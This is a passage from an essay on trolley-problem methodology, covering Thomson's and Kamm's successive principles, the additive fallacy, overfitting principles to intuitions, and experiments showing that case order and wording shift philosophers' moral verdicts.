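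Thomson next considered the idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that one must not treat a person merely as a means. To make it precise, she asked whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not, because he needs the visitor's organs, but the bystander could, because he needs only an alternative track. This test no longer distinguishes the two cases if the side track bends round and rejoins the main line behind the five. The trolley would then come back and kill them if the body of the one man, who is very fat, did not stop it, so the bystander needs him as much as the surgeon needs the visitor. Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference. The idea also doesn't explain the hospital gas case, where making the gas seems wrong even though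 the staff would not be using the sixth patient.

Her own solution was a "distributive exemption" from the usual ban on killing, which lets us make something that already threatens many people threaten fewer. It permits turning the trolley, with or without the loop, but not making the gas, which introduces a new danger. The exemption needs a restriction, however, because of a case from her 1976 paper. You are standing on a footbridge next to a fat man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that this would be wrong, although it also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five. In 1976 she had suggested that the agent must do something to the threat and not to a person. By 1985 she described her earlier self as "blundering around in the dark", and required instead that the agent's means not infringe a right of the one person.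 Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto an empty stretch of track infringes nobody's rights.

This restriction also needed amendments. If the man is leaning on the handrail, you can topple him by wobbling it, which infringes no right. Thomson therefore widened "means" to include everything one must succeed in doing by wobbling the handrail, such as toppling him. In another case, the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. Other people told Thomson that doing so was clearly permissible, so she limited the restriction to "stringent" rights. Then she imagined a mayor who has guaranteed convalescents that no trolley will ever run on a disused track where they picnic. She thought the mayor plainly may not turn a trolley onto one of them, and was surprised that some people disagreed.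 She concluded that they must think the right less stringent than she did. Without a separate measure of stringency, she could explain any verdict about the mayor this way. Thomson also acknowledged a larger gap, which was that it was not clear to her why only redirecting a threat should be exempt.

### Kamm's principles

The American philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a counterexample to Thomson's principle that is consistent with Thomson's verdicts on trolley cases. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) imagines the five seated on a large turntable, or lazy Susan. Nobody can redirect the trolley, but a bystander can swing the five out of its way. When they reach safety, their weight dislodges some rocks, which kill someone else. Turning the table seems permissible to Kamm, but it doesn't redistribute an existing threat, since the rocks were harmless until the five landed near them.

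Kamm's replacement is a *Principle of Permissible Harm*, which she has revised over many years. On this principle, whether a harm is permissible depends on how the good and the harm come about. When the trolley is the only danger to the five, their being safe consists in its moving away and is not an effect of it. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's moving away. Stated roughly, the version in the lectures has four parts.

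- An act is permissible if the greater good, or a part of it, causes the lesser harm. The five reach safety, and their being there brings down the rocks.
- It is also permissible if the harm comes from something that has the greater good as its flip side, as turning the trolley does.
- It is wrong if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm. One may not set off a bomb that stops the trolley if a fragment will kill a bystander.
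- It is wrong if the harm is itself a mere means to the good and another mere means brings it about, as when someone topples a man from a bridge.

The word "directly" matters. If a harmless gas will cure five patients but will also shift the air and carry germs to someone else, Kamm thinks the staff may release it.

The loop case is harder, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the one man. Many philosophers also regard it as the worst case for double effect, since whoever turns the trolley seems to intend the collision. Kamm proposed a *Doctrine of Triple Effect*, which separates doing something *in order that* an effect will occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, reports her example. You want to give a party for fun, but you would not give it if you had to clear up alone. You expect your guests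 to feel indebted and help, so you give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Similarly, Kamm argues, the bystander turns the trolley in order to stop it hitting the five from the front, and does so only because the man on the loop will stop it coming round the back. As evidence that the bystander does not intend the collision, she points out that he need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push to make sure it hits the man.

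Liao doubts that the distinction applies. Having fun and avoiding a mess are different aims, but the bystander has a single aim, which is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from any direction, and the man's body is a means to that. Liao also rejects the test of the extra push. Suppose that an enemy asks you to pass the nuts, you know that he has a deadly allergy, and you pass them so that he will die. You may have no plan to try again if he declines them, but you still intended to kill him. Liao seems right, and that leaves Kamm without a good reason to deny that the collision is intended.

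Kamm supplied a counterexample to the Principle of Permissible Harm. A trolley and a tractor are both heading towards the five. If a bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one person on the side track and press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible, but the principle forbids it. The tractor is still coming when the trolley moves away, so the five's safety is not the flip side of turning the trolley. Kamm attributes the problem to generalising from "too narrow a set of cases". She suggests that, when the death is only a side effect, it is enough for the act to remove one of the threats.

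### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew the verdict that had started much of this debate, that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five. As Kamm reports the argument, the bystander now has a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson held that someone who wants to do a good deed may not impose the burden on another person if he could bear it himself. The bystander does not have to sacrifice himself, and most of us would not, so he should let the five die. Even if he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to impose on a stranger a sacrifice that he would refuse to make. She added that the man on the side track has not consented to die and does not have to. The driver is different, because he will kill five people if he does not steer away.

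This restores Foot's principle by giving up the main verdict against it. Reflective equilibrium allows this, but Rawls had asked anyone who discards a verdict to explain the mistake, and Thomson tried to do so. She suggested that people judge a killing partly by how drastic an assault it involves, and that merely turning a trolley seems mild. Kamm tests this explanation with a case in which a bystander can save the five by turning a second trolley into the first, but the second trolley will run over one person on the way. This bystander also merely turns a trolley, but Kamm doubts that people would find it permissible.

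She also rejects the argument. I may shield the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off and kill someone else, even if I would not do so when it would bounce towards me. A country may draft soldiers who would not have volunteered and had no duty to. In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver attacks the step from what is decent to what is permissible. Someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives perhaps should not feel entitled to impose a cost on others, but it does not follow that he may not save them. Kamm thinks Foot's principle, even restored, permits too much. A driver who can save the five only by pressing a button that drops a man from a bridge would kill one instead of killing five, but pressing it still seems wrong.

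The table follows the main line of the dispute. Each verdict is the one that the principle's critic gave.

| Principle | Case against it | Verdict | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm one may not aim at may be allowed as a side effect | Making the gas kills a sixth patient | wrong | The duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help |
| The duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help | A bystander turns the trolley | permissible | Do not use a person merely as a means |
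| Do not use a person merely as a means | The side track loops back | permissible | One may make an existing threat fall on fewer people |
| One may make an existing threat fall on fewer people | Pushing a man off a footbridge | wrong | The same, without infringing a stringent right |
| The same, without infringing a stringent right | The turntable and the rocks | permissible | The good, or its flip side, may cause the harm |
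| The good, or its flip side, may cause the harm | The trolley and the tractor | permissible | Removing one threat may be enough |
| A bystander may turn the trolley | He could turn it onto himself | wrong | Back to the duty not to injure |
| Back to the duty not to injure | The driver drops a man from a bridge | wrong | Look at how the killing happens, not who does it |

### A small sample of the cases

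The replacements became more complicated without settling the matter, partly because there are so many possible cases. Consider ten features that come up in these papers. The agent may be about to kill the five or only to let them die, may have caused the danger, and may redirect a threat or create one. The agent may also need the victim's body, touch him, infringe some lesser right of his, have promised him safety, or be able to take the harm instead. The victim may have consented, and the five may be to blame for their own danger. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. A few may be impossible, but the total grows if the number of people or the probability of death can also vary.

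Thomson's 1985 paper is rich in examples, but its roughly twenty cases cover at most about 2 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten features. Checking whether one feature makes a difference in every setting would take 512 pairs of cases, and checking all ten would take 5,120.

A small sample can be good enough if it is representative, as in an opinion poll, but philosophers don't choose their cases to be representative. Kamm says that they construct them, as scientists construct experiments, so that one theory will permit what another forbids. Such cases help decide between two theories, but they don't show how often either is right. Suppose that a principle gives the correct answer in 95 per cent of the 1,024 combinations. It still fails in 51 of them, enough for critics to publish a new counterexample every year for fifty years. A worse principle could have no published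 counterexamples because nobody has looked for them.

### The additive fallacy

Even well-chosen pairs of cases can mislead. *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross, 2008) discusses a famous pair by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

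The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) identified the problem with such arguments in *The Additive Fallacy*. They assume that if a factor matters in one situation, it matters in all of them. That would follow if each factor added a fixed amount to the case for or against an act, whatever else was true. But factors might combine in other ways. For example, one might multiply the effect of another.

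Suppose we score the objection to an act as 4 + 6 × K × N. K is 1 if the agent kills and 0 if the agent lets someone die. N is 1 if the victim is innocent and 0 if the victim is trying to murder the agent.

| Victim | Agent lets the victim die | Agent kills the victim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent person | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Would-be murderer | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A philosopher who compares only the two cases in the bottom row will find that killing makes no difference. He may then assign a score of 4 to killing an innocent patient for organs. If saving five lives justifies any act that scores up to 7, he will permit the operation, although its real score is 10. A philosopher who compares only the top row will make the opposite mistake. He will add 6 points for every killing and object to killing in self-defence as strongly as to the transplant. Both measured the difference correctly in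 a perfectly matched pair, but they wrongly applied it to cases where another factor multiplies it by a different number.

Kamm accepts the general point. She writes in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), in a passage that Norcross quotes, "A property can behave differently in one context than in another." Norcross replies that anybody can say this about any pair. Rachels's cases both take place in bathrooms, and it would be ridiculous to answer him that killing might be worse than letting die in other rooms. It is fair to ask someone who thinks that a factor matters only in some settings to explain why, and a claim about self-defence can meet that demand more easily than a claim about bathrooms. But Rachels should also give a reason to think that his pair is typical.

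Verdicts with only two values create a further difficulty. If Smith and Jones each score an extra 20 for murderous greed, their totals are 30 and 24. Both are far above any plausible limit, so the verdict is "wrong" in both cases, and an observer may not feel the difference of 6. A pair of cases could therefore hide a factor even if factors did simply add up.

Kamm tries to get round the problem by moving a feature from one kind of act to the other. When we let someone die, that person loses only a life that our help would have sustained. Some killings share this feature, such as killing a person whom one is keeping alive. If the feature makes those killings less bad, Kamm argues, then letting die is better in itself, because it always has the feature. Norcross objects that what matters would then be the feature, not the difference between killing and letting die. If a pint of Guinness a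 day is good for you and a half-pint is not, he says, the difference that matters is between a pint and a half-pint, not between a pint and a glass. Someone who wants a principle to predict verdicts could readily accept this correction, since it replaces a rough factor with a more exact one.

### Overfitting

Amending a principle to fit each new case also risks fitting it to mistaken intuitions. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compared choosing moral principles to drawing a curve through points on a graph. If the measurements contain errors, a curve that passes through every point will follow the errors too, and a smoother one will fit new measurements better. Similarly, the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler our principles should be. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) developed the comparison in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming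 Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that moral intuitions are less reliable than many had hoped, citing history, psychology and the inconsistencies philosophers have found among our convictions. He concluded that we should judge a theory by how well it handles whole classes of cases, and should not dismiss it for a few counterexamples.

Suppose that killing one person to save five is permissible when, and only when, it is done by redirecting a threat. A philosopher collects intuitive verdicts on 20 cases. Two of the verdicts are mistaken, one about a looping track and one about a turntable. This principle matches the other 18. The philosopher then adds exceptions for loops and turntables, and the amended principle matches all 20 verdicts, including the two mistaken ones.

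Now take 100 new cases, 20 of which involve a loop or a turntable, and suppose that intuition errs at the same rate in every kind of case. The simple principle is right about all 100 and matches 90 of the intuitive verdicts. The amended principle matches 72 of the 80 verdicts on ordinary cases. It is wrong about all 20 of the others, so it matches only the two verdicts there that are also wrong, for a total of 74.

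| | Matches on the first 20 verdicts | Matches on 100 new verdicts | Correct answers in 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple principle | 18 | 90 | 100 |
| With two exceptions | 20 | 74 | 80 |

If the exceptions were real, the last two columns would be swapped and the first would be unchanged. So the philosopher cannot use fit on the original cases to decide whether to add the exceptions. An estimate of how often intuition errs can help. If it errs one time in ten, the chance of at least two errors in 20 verdicts is about 61 per cent, so two misfits are no reason to reject the simple principle. If it errs one time in a hundred, the chance is under 2 per cent, and the simple principle is probably false.

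New cases can separate the two principles, but only if the errors in people's verdicts are independent. If a shared bias makes people misjudge every turntable case, the amended principle will predict their verdicts very well and still be wrong about what is permissible. It will then be descriptively but not normatively adequate, and collecting more verdicts will not reveal the error.

The history of the trolley problem shows some signs of overfitting. Each principle matched the cases its author had in mind and failed on a new one, often soon afterwards. This does not prove overfitting, because the critics were looking for failures and would have found some in a good principle too. A fairer test would have been to state a principle, draw new cases at random from a fixed range, and count how many it matched, but none of the papers in the sequence did this.

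### In defence of the piecemeal method

Kamm describes her procedure more explicitly than most. In the passage from *Intricate Ethics* that Norcross quotes, she advises philosophers to consider as many of their own judgements about cases as necessary. They should not dismiss a judgement as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle, but should assume that some other principle can account for all the judgements and "be prepared to be surprised" at what it is. She thinks one person who analyses her own judgements in depth will achieve more than a survey would. Once a principle fits, she asks whether it expresses some morally important idea. The Kamm lectures suggest that her principle might rest on the difference between substituting one person for others as the victim of a harm and subordinating that person to them.

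The comparison with experiments is most apt when the cases are nearly alike. People who reject pushing a man off the footbridge might be reacting to the physical contact, so Kamm has a machine topple him at the press of a button, and still finds it wrong. The driver and the bystander differ in where they are and whether they started the trolley. Kamm imagines a driver who has been thrown clear and is standing next to the switch. If he did nothing, he would only be letting the five die, though he would also become their killer. She thinks he is permitted to turn the trolley, which suggests that Foot's distinction is not what makes turning permissible. A random sample of 20 combinations would probably contain no pair as informative as these.

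Philosophers using this method have also found distinctions that nobody had stated before. They had little reason to separate redirecting a danger from introducing one until Foot's gas case and Thomson's switch. The turntable case first gave them much reason to ask whether a harm comes from rescuing people or from their having been rescued. Even someone who rejects Kamm's final principle can use these distinctions as candidate features in a better-designed study.

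Her principle may also be complicated because the truth is complicated, as Rawls's comparison with grammar would suggest. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* offers a related argument against giving up intuitions for the sake of theory. People accept physical theories that contradict common sense because those theories help them predict and control events. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers do not even agree on what would support one. So when a compelling verdict conflicts with an elegant theory, there is often no good reason to side with the theory. Hanson's argument that we should prefer simpler principles as the error rate rises does not quite answer this. We have no agreed set of correct moral answers from which to estimate the error rate.

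To follow Kamm's advice is to assume that the rate is very low. An investigator who always looks for a principle that fits every judgement will treat each misfit as a discovery, and in the worked example would have added both exceptions. Kamm's demand that a principle express an underlying idea limits this, since "except on turntables" expresses none. But the limit is weak if the philosopher looks for the idea only after the principle fits, because a resourceful person can find a rationale for many distinctions.

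### Critics of the method

Norcross, a utilitarian of sorts, says that following Kamm's method would barely give him enough for a short article, because one simple principle already fits his judgements. More seriously, he says he tried some of her crucial cases on students, colleagues, friends and family and found nobody who shared her verdicts. If so, her principle may describe her own morality very exactly but other people's less well. Norcross also reports that his students' verdicts changed with the order of the cases and with the addition of options they called irrelevant, which suggests an error rate well above zero.

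In *What Does Matter?* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried objects to the cases themselves and argues for abandoning the trolley problem. In almost all of the cases, the agent knows exactly who will die. But most of the harm people do to one another comes from acts such as driving, building and manufacturing, which impose a small risk on many strangers. A principle about killing one identified person to save five gives no guidance on a product that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million users. Forbidding every such risk would rule out ordinary life, but permitting some requires a way of weighing risks against benefits, which the principle's defenders had hoped to avoid.

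Foot knew that certainty about outcomes was unrealistic. She assumed it on purpose, to test whether intention mattered in itself, and pointed out that in medicine the outcome sometimes is certain. This is a reasonable defence of a single experiment. But over the next fifty years the outcome was certain in nearly every case, so nobody could tell from the cases what happens when it is uncertain. Fried's criticism is in effect that the literature has sampled only the combinations in which the outcome is certain, and that these are the less important half.

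A more radical criticism is that verdicts are the wrong kind of thing to test a moral principle against. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, distinguishes evidence, which answers "How do you know?", from reasons, which answer "Why?" Paw prints and an overturned dustbin are evidence that there is a raccoon in the house, but they are not why there is one. An example of a reason is that it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story because it would hurt her feelings. On Makin's view, a philosopher who treats intuitions as data confuses the two, because the fact that somebody finds the transplant wrong is not what makes it wrong. Makin concludes that we are right to reject a general principle when it conflicts with a strongly held verdict, so the method can never correct our verdicts, which is what its users most want.

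The distinction is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A mathematician can check a conjecture on a million numbers and treat the results as evidence for it without thinking that they make it true. A moral philosopher could treat verdicts the same way and look for the reasons separately. And if strongly held verdicts always defeated principles, no argument from principle could have moved the white Southerners who found it obvious that slavery was justified. Makin's criticism also applies only to those who want to learn what is right. Which principles account for people's verdicts is a question about people, and the verdicts are evidence for answering it in the ordinary sense, like the paw prints.

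## Are the verdicts good evidence? Experiments on philosophers and the dispute over what they show

Philosophers who test principles against verdicts assume that a verdict is a response to the case itself. If it also depends on which case the person read just before, a principle that fits the verdict will partly reflect the order of the cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran two experiments to find out how much order affects verdicts and whether philosophical training reduces the effect.

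### The 2012 experiment

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. About 280 of the participants were philosophers, according to Cushman and Greene (2011) in *The Philosopher in the Theater*. One pair contrasted a bystander who turns a runaway boxcar onto one person to save five ("Switch") with a bystander who pushes someone into its path ("Push"). Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many gave the two acts the same rating.

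| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most of the shift is in judgments of Switch. People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then call Switch bad to match, while those who see Switch first tend to accept it but still reject Push.

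At the end of the questionnaire, participants judged whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is worse than causing it as a side effect of saving them. Those who said it is worse counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, against 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. In another pair of cases, about moral luck, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect, against 28 per cent when both came in the opposite order. For the ethics specialists, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Non-philosophers showed no such shift, perhaps because many did not connect the principle with the earlier cases.

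The effect of order on principles is a more serious problem for anyone trying to extract principles than its effect on verdicts. Someone who knows that verdicts are unstable can collect more of them, or reject the occasional verdict that conflicts with a well-supported principle. But suppose one philosopher reads Switch first, rates the two acts differently and accepts double effect, while another reads Push first, rates them the same and rejects it. Each has verdicts and a principle that fit together, so both pass the test of reflective equilibrium, even though their principles conflict only because they read the cases in a different order. Schwitzgebel concludes that skill in philosophy shows up here as skill in choosing principles to rationalise verdicts after the fact.

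The order in which philosophers as a profession first encounter cases might matter in the same way. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested that philosophers accept turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case partly because she presented it alongside the ordinary switch case. Otsuka had shown undergraduates the footbridge case first and then a looping version of it, and most of those who voted by show of hands thought it wrong to kill the one person in both cases. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions.

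### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments they had not contacted before. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds after each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or "Drop". In Drop, the agent pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor, and the victim falls into the boxcar's path. A rating of 4 meant the act was neither good nor bad, and higher ratings meant it was worse.

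| Act | Mean rating when shown first | Mean rating when shown second | Size of shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The average verdict on Switch thus moved from mildly good to slightly bad. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer but shifted just as much. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these issues, or had held a stable opinion before the experiment, also shifted just as much. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26 to 56 per cent. This shift was larger than that of other philosophers, but there were only 99 of these specialists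 and the difference could be due to chance.

The shift in principles did not reappear. Philosophers endorsed double effect 59 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of their philosophers were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and in the condition closest to the original, which is too few for a fair comparison. They did find that philosophers who had seen Push instead of Drop answered differently when asked whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them less personally. But even in the 2012 study, order shifted philosophers' views on only two of the three principles tested, and part of the contrast between 70 and 28 per cent came from an unpredicted effect in which the moral-luck cases changed opinions about double effect. It is therefore well established that the Switch verdict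 is unstable, but the claim that order changes philosophers' principles rests mainly on one study that a larger one failed to confirm.

### Other biases, and some stable verdicts

The 2015 experiment also tested a famous effect of wording. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 79 per cent did when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths.

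Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered study. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in "the five swimmers being saved" and others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". The wording made a significant difference to laypeople's verdicts but not to philosophers', though Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the laypeople's result would not survive a correction for multiple tests. Only the disease problem produced a clearly significant effect in philosophers. Across all five, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not significant.

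One reported bias seems not to exist. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves than when they imagined someone else doing it. In Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study, who was imagined doing the act made no clear difference to either group's judgments.

Some of the verdicts in the order experiments were also stable. Participants rated Push as bad on average whichever case came first, and only 2 per cent of participants in 2015 rated Switch as worse than its partner. Order changed how large a difference people saw between the acts, but hardly ever which act they thought worse. There is therefore better evidence for a principle that only ranks the two acts than for one that determines whether turning the boxcar is permissible. Even rankings may not always be reliable. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral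 judgements can reverse completely from one task to another, which supports the view that people sometimes construct them in the moment.

Verdicts can also change over time. Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which people judged the same dilemmas on three occasions about a week apart. Some accepted a moral claim on one occasion and not on another. The researchers compared their results with those of other moral questionnaires and found that the dilemmas did not stand out, even though they are difficult by design.

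### How many people does order affect?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the 2012 results threaten philosophers less than they seem to. Most philosophers already knew the cases and could have repeated opinions they had formed years before. Since they were not forming new intuitions, one would expect no order effect, whether or not they are experts, so the effect that was found needs explaining. Rini thinks the best explanations involve fleeting or uncertain reactions, which Rawls had excluded from the start by admitting only considered judgements. She also calculates, from the gap between 70 and 28 per cent, that order affected only 42 per cent of philosophers.

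The 2015 experiment weakens the appeal to considered judgements, because philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. They may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were, but a theorist who picks out considered judgements by introspection could make the same mistake. The figure of 42 per cent is the minimum share of philosophers whose answers depended on the order. If the order had led 50 per cent of philosophers to reject the principle and another 8 per cent to accept it, the gap would still be 42 points, though 58 per cent would have changed their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related criticism of the whole literature in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that experiments that show different versions to different people cannot accurately measure how widespread framing effects are, so they tested four of these effects by giving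 the same people both versions.

In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) says that if order so easily sways even expert judgements, those judgements "might not be stable enough to serve as secure grounds" for philosophical theories, and that seems right for Switch.

### The argument from irrelevant factors

Order effects are one instance of a more general argument against using verdicts as evidence.

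1. People's verdicts on a certain kind of case depend on some factor.
2. That factor is morally irrelevant.
3. A verdict that depends on a morally irrelevant factor is poor evidence about what is right.
4. So these verdicts are poor evidence for or against a moral principle.

Peter Singer's version concerns distance. People judge failing to help the drowning child more harshly than failing to help the distant one, which Singer attributes to the first child being nearby. He holds that nearness does not matter morally and concludes that the lenient verdict about the distant child deserves no weight. The philosopher Peter Unger argues similarly that people respond to how conspicuous the suffering is. He also attributes many verdicts on trolley-style cases to rules he considers silly, such as the rule that moving a person into an object is harder to justify than moving the object into the person.

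The version developed by Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, concerns physical force. People object more to pushing someone in front of a train than to dropping them in front of it with a switch, but when they notice this, they often reject the distinction. Cushman and Greene quote one participant who felt "fooled by the line-pulling", which had seemed more passive than pushing. Greene infers that our horror at the footbridge case is a poor objection to saving the greater number.

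The ratings from 2015 suggest that this argument accounts for about half of the difference between Push and Switch. Push averaged 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7, so replacing the push with a trapdoor removes 0.8 of the 1.6 points. A defender of double effect can still appeal to the other 0.8, which remains when nobody touches the victim.

Cushman and Greene offer a different explanation for the belief that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. If John rolls a ball at some bowling pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them, people think John did more than Jane to cause the pins to fall, and intended it more. Nothing moral is at stake, so the distinction between acting and omitting may enter moral judgement from the way people ordinarily think about causes. A brain-imaging study supports this account. An area associated with the deliberate use of rules was most active in the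 people who condemned harmful omissions most strongly, which suggests that it takes extra thought to treat an omission as being as bad as an action. This explains where the belief comes from, but it does not establish premise 2. Causing a death may really be worse than failing to prevent one, in which case people who are quick to notice causes would be responding to something relevant.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

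Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, observes that Singer and Unger rely on moral intuitions too, such as the intuition that distance or conspicuousness does not matter. Their arguments therefore cannot show that intuition in general is unreliable. They show that an intuition about whether a factor matters conflicts with an intuition about a case. One could give up either intuition or, like the sceptic, suspend judgement about both.

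This reply works better against arguments about distance and force than against arguments about order. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that identical acts have the same moral status, so if the same act seems permissible after one story and wrong after another, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. The case is almost as clear when verdicts differ between equivalent wordings, though people can dispute whether the wordings are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give them a good reason to find the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have the same effect wherever the question appears, but when a question came second, answers moved towards those that people give to the opposite wording.

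Another reply is that a bias in some verdicts need not affect all of them. Butterfill (2025) points out that the framing effects discovered so far do not explain certain patterns of judgement, in which people see a moral difference between one pair of agents but not between another pair. Someone who wants to discredit those patterns has to find a bias that would produce them. The ratings of Push also support this reply, since an effect that moves Switch by a full point and Push by 0.3 is no reason to distrust both equally.

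The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that so many influences distort intuitions that nobody is justified in trusting one without independent support. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, replies that people have some justification for trusting their intuitions if they know what can distort them and are willing to reconsider when there is evidence of distortion. This standard is reasonable but hard to meet. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to imagine other ways of describing the case, and many of the philosophers already knew about framing effects, but neither the instruction nor the knowledge reduced the bias. People may need an experiment, rather than their own reflection, to find out whether order has influenced a verdict.

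### From describing intuitions to giving advice

Even perfectly stable verdicts would face an older objection. In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, the English philosopher R. M. Hare complained that Rawls treated people's considered judgements as facts that a moral theory must fit, just as a scientific theory must fit observations, although they are only facts about what people think. Because Rawls counted only the views of the author and the reader, Hare considered the result a kind of subjectivism. A year later, Singer added that the correct theory would then depend on whose judgements one started from.

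John Mikhail replies that Hare and Singer treat two separate steps as one. A theorist first looks for principles that describe people's considered judgements, and the right test at this step is whether the principles fit those judgements. Whether the principles are justified is a further question with its own tests. Rawls's 1951 paper supports this reading, because fitting people's judgements was only one of its tests for a justifiable principle.

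The reply defends the descriptive project, since a psychologist can state the principles behind a slave-owner's verdicts without endorsing them, just as a linguist can describe a dialect without recommending it. It does not justify any of those principles. But an accurate description can help with justification by showing people which of their principles they are unwilling to defend. For example, people rejected the distinction between pushing and line-pulling only when they realised that it was influencing them.

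### Huemer's screening of intuitions

Huemer thinks that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from intuitions, yet he wants to discard many of them. He distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are evidence that an intuition is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are only reasons to distrust its source. Evidence that evolution made us feel that incest is wrong would undercut the feeling without showing that incest is permissible. One can therefore criticise an intuition on factual grounds, without first trusting another intuition that contradicts it.

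He proposes to screen intuitions in four ways.

- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, not on any single one.
- Avoid those that are not widely shared, are specific to one's own culture, or favour its practices over other people's.
- Distrust those that favour behaviour which helps people to reproduce, especially if they do not fit with others.
- Distrust those that favour oneself.

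To show why fit matters, Huemer imagines six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same number plate and the other four report four different ones. The detective can trust the two who agree, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the chance that any two would pick the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. But this reasoning relies on the detective having interviewed the witnesses separately. If a philosopher adopts double effect *because* of a verdict about Switch, the agreement between the principle and the verdict is much weaker evidence, as it would be if one witness had talked to the other.

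Huemer has most confidence in what he calls *formal* intuitions, which constrain moral theories but are not themselves judgments that something is good or bad. One example is that "better than" is transitive, so if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. He shows how such intuitions might overturn the common belief that it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways even to give others a slightly greater benefit. Suppose that two acts affect two people as follows.

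| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | −1 | +2 |
| Act B | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

If each act harms someone in a forbidden way, each is wrong. Yet doing both seems permissible, because it leaves both people better off. These judgments conflict with the formal principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. Huemer doesn't regard the conflict as decisive, and he lists several possible replies.

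The formal principle is less secure than it looks. Suppose two drugs are each poisonous alone but cure a patient when taken together. It is wrong to give the first and wrong to give the second, but right to give both. Huemer also states a more careful version, on which doing both A and B is wrong if A is wrong and B is wrong *given that one does A*. The drugs are not a counterexample to this version, because the second drug is harmless once the patient has had the first. But philosophers often have to repair other general principles in the same way. Huemer himself warns that people accept generalisations because they think only of typical cases, and this seems to apply to formal intuitions too.

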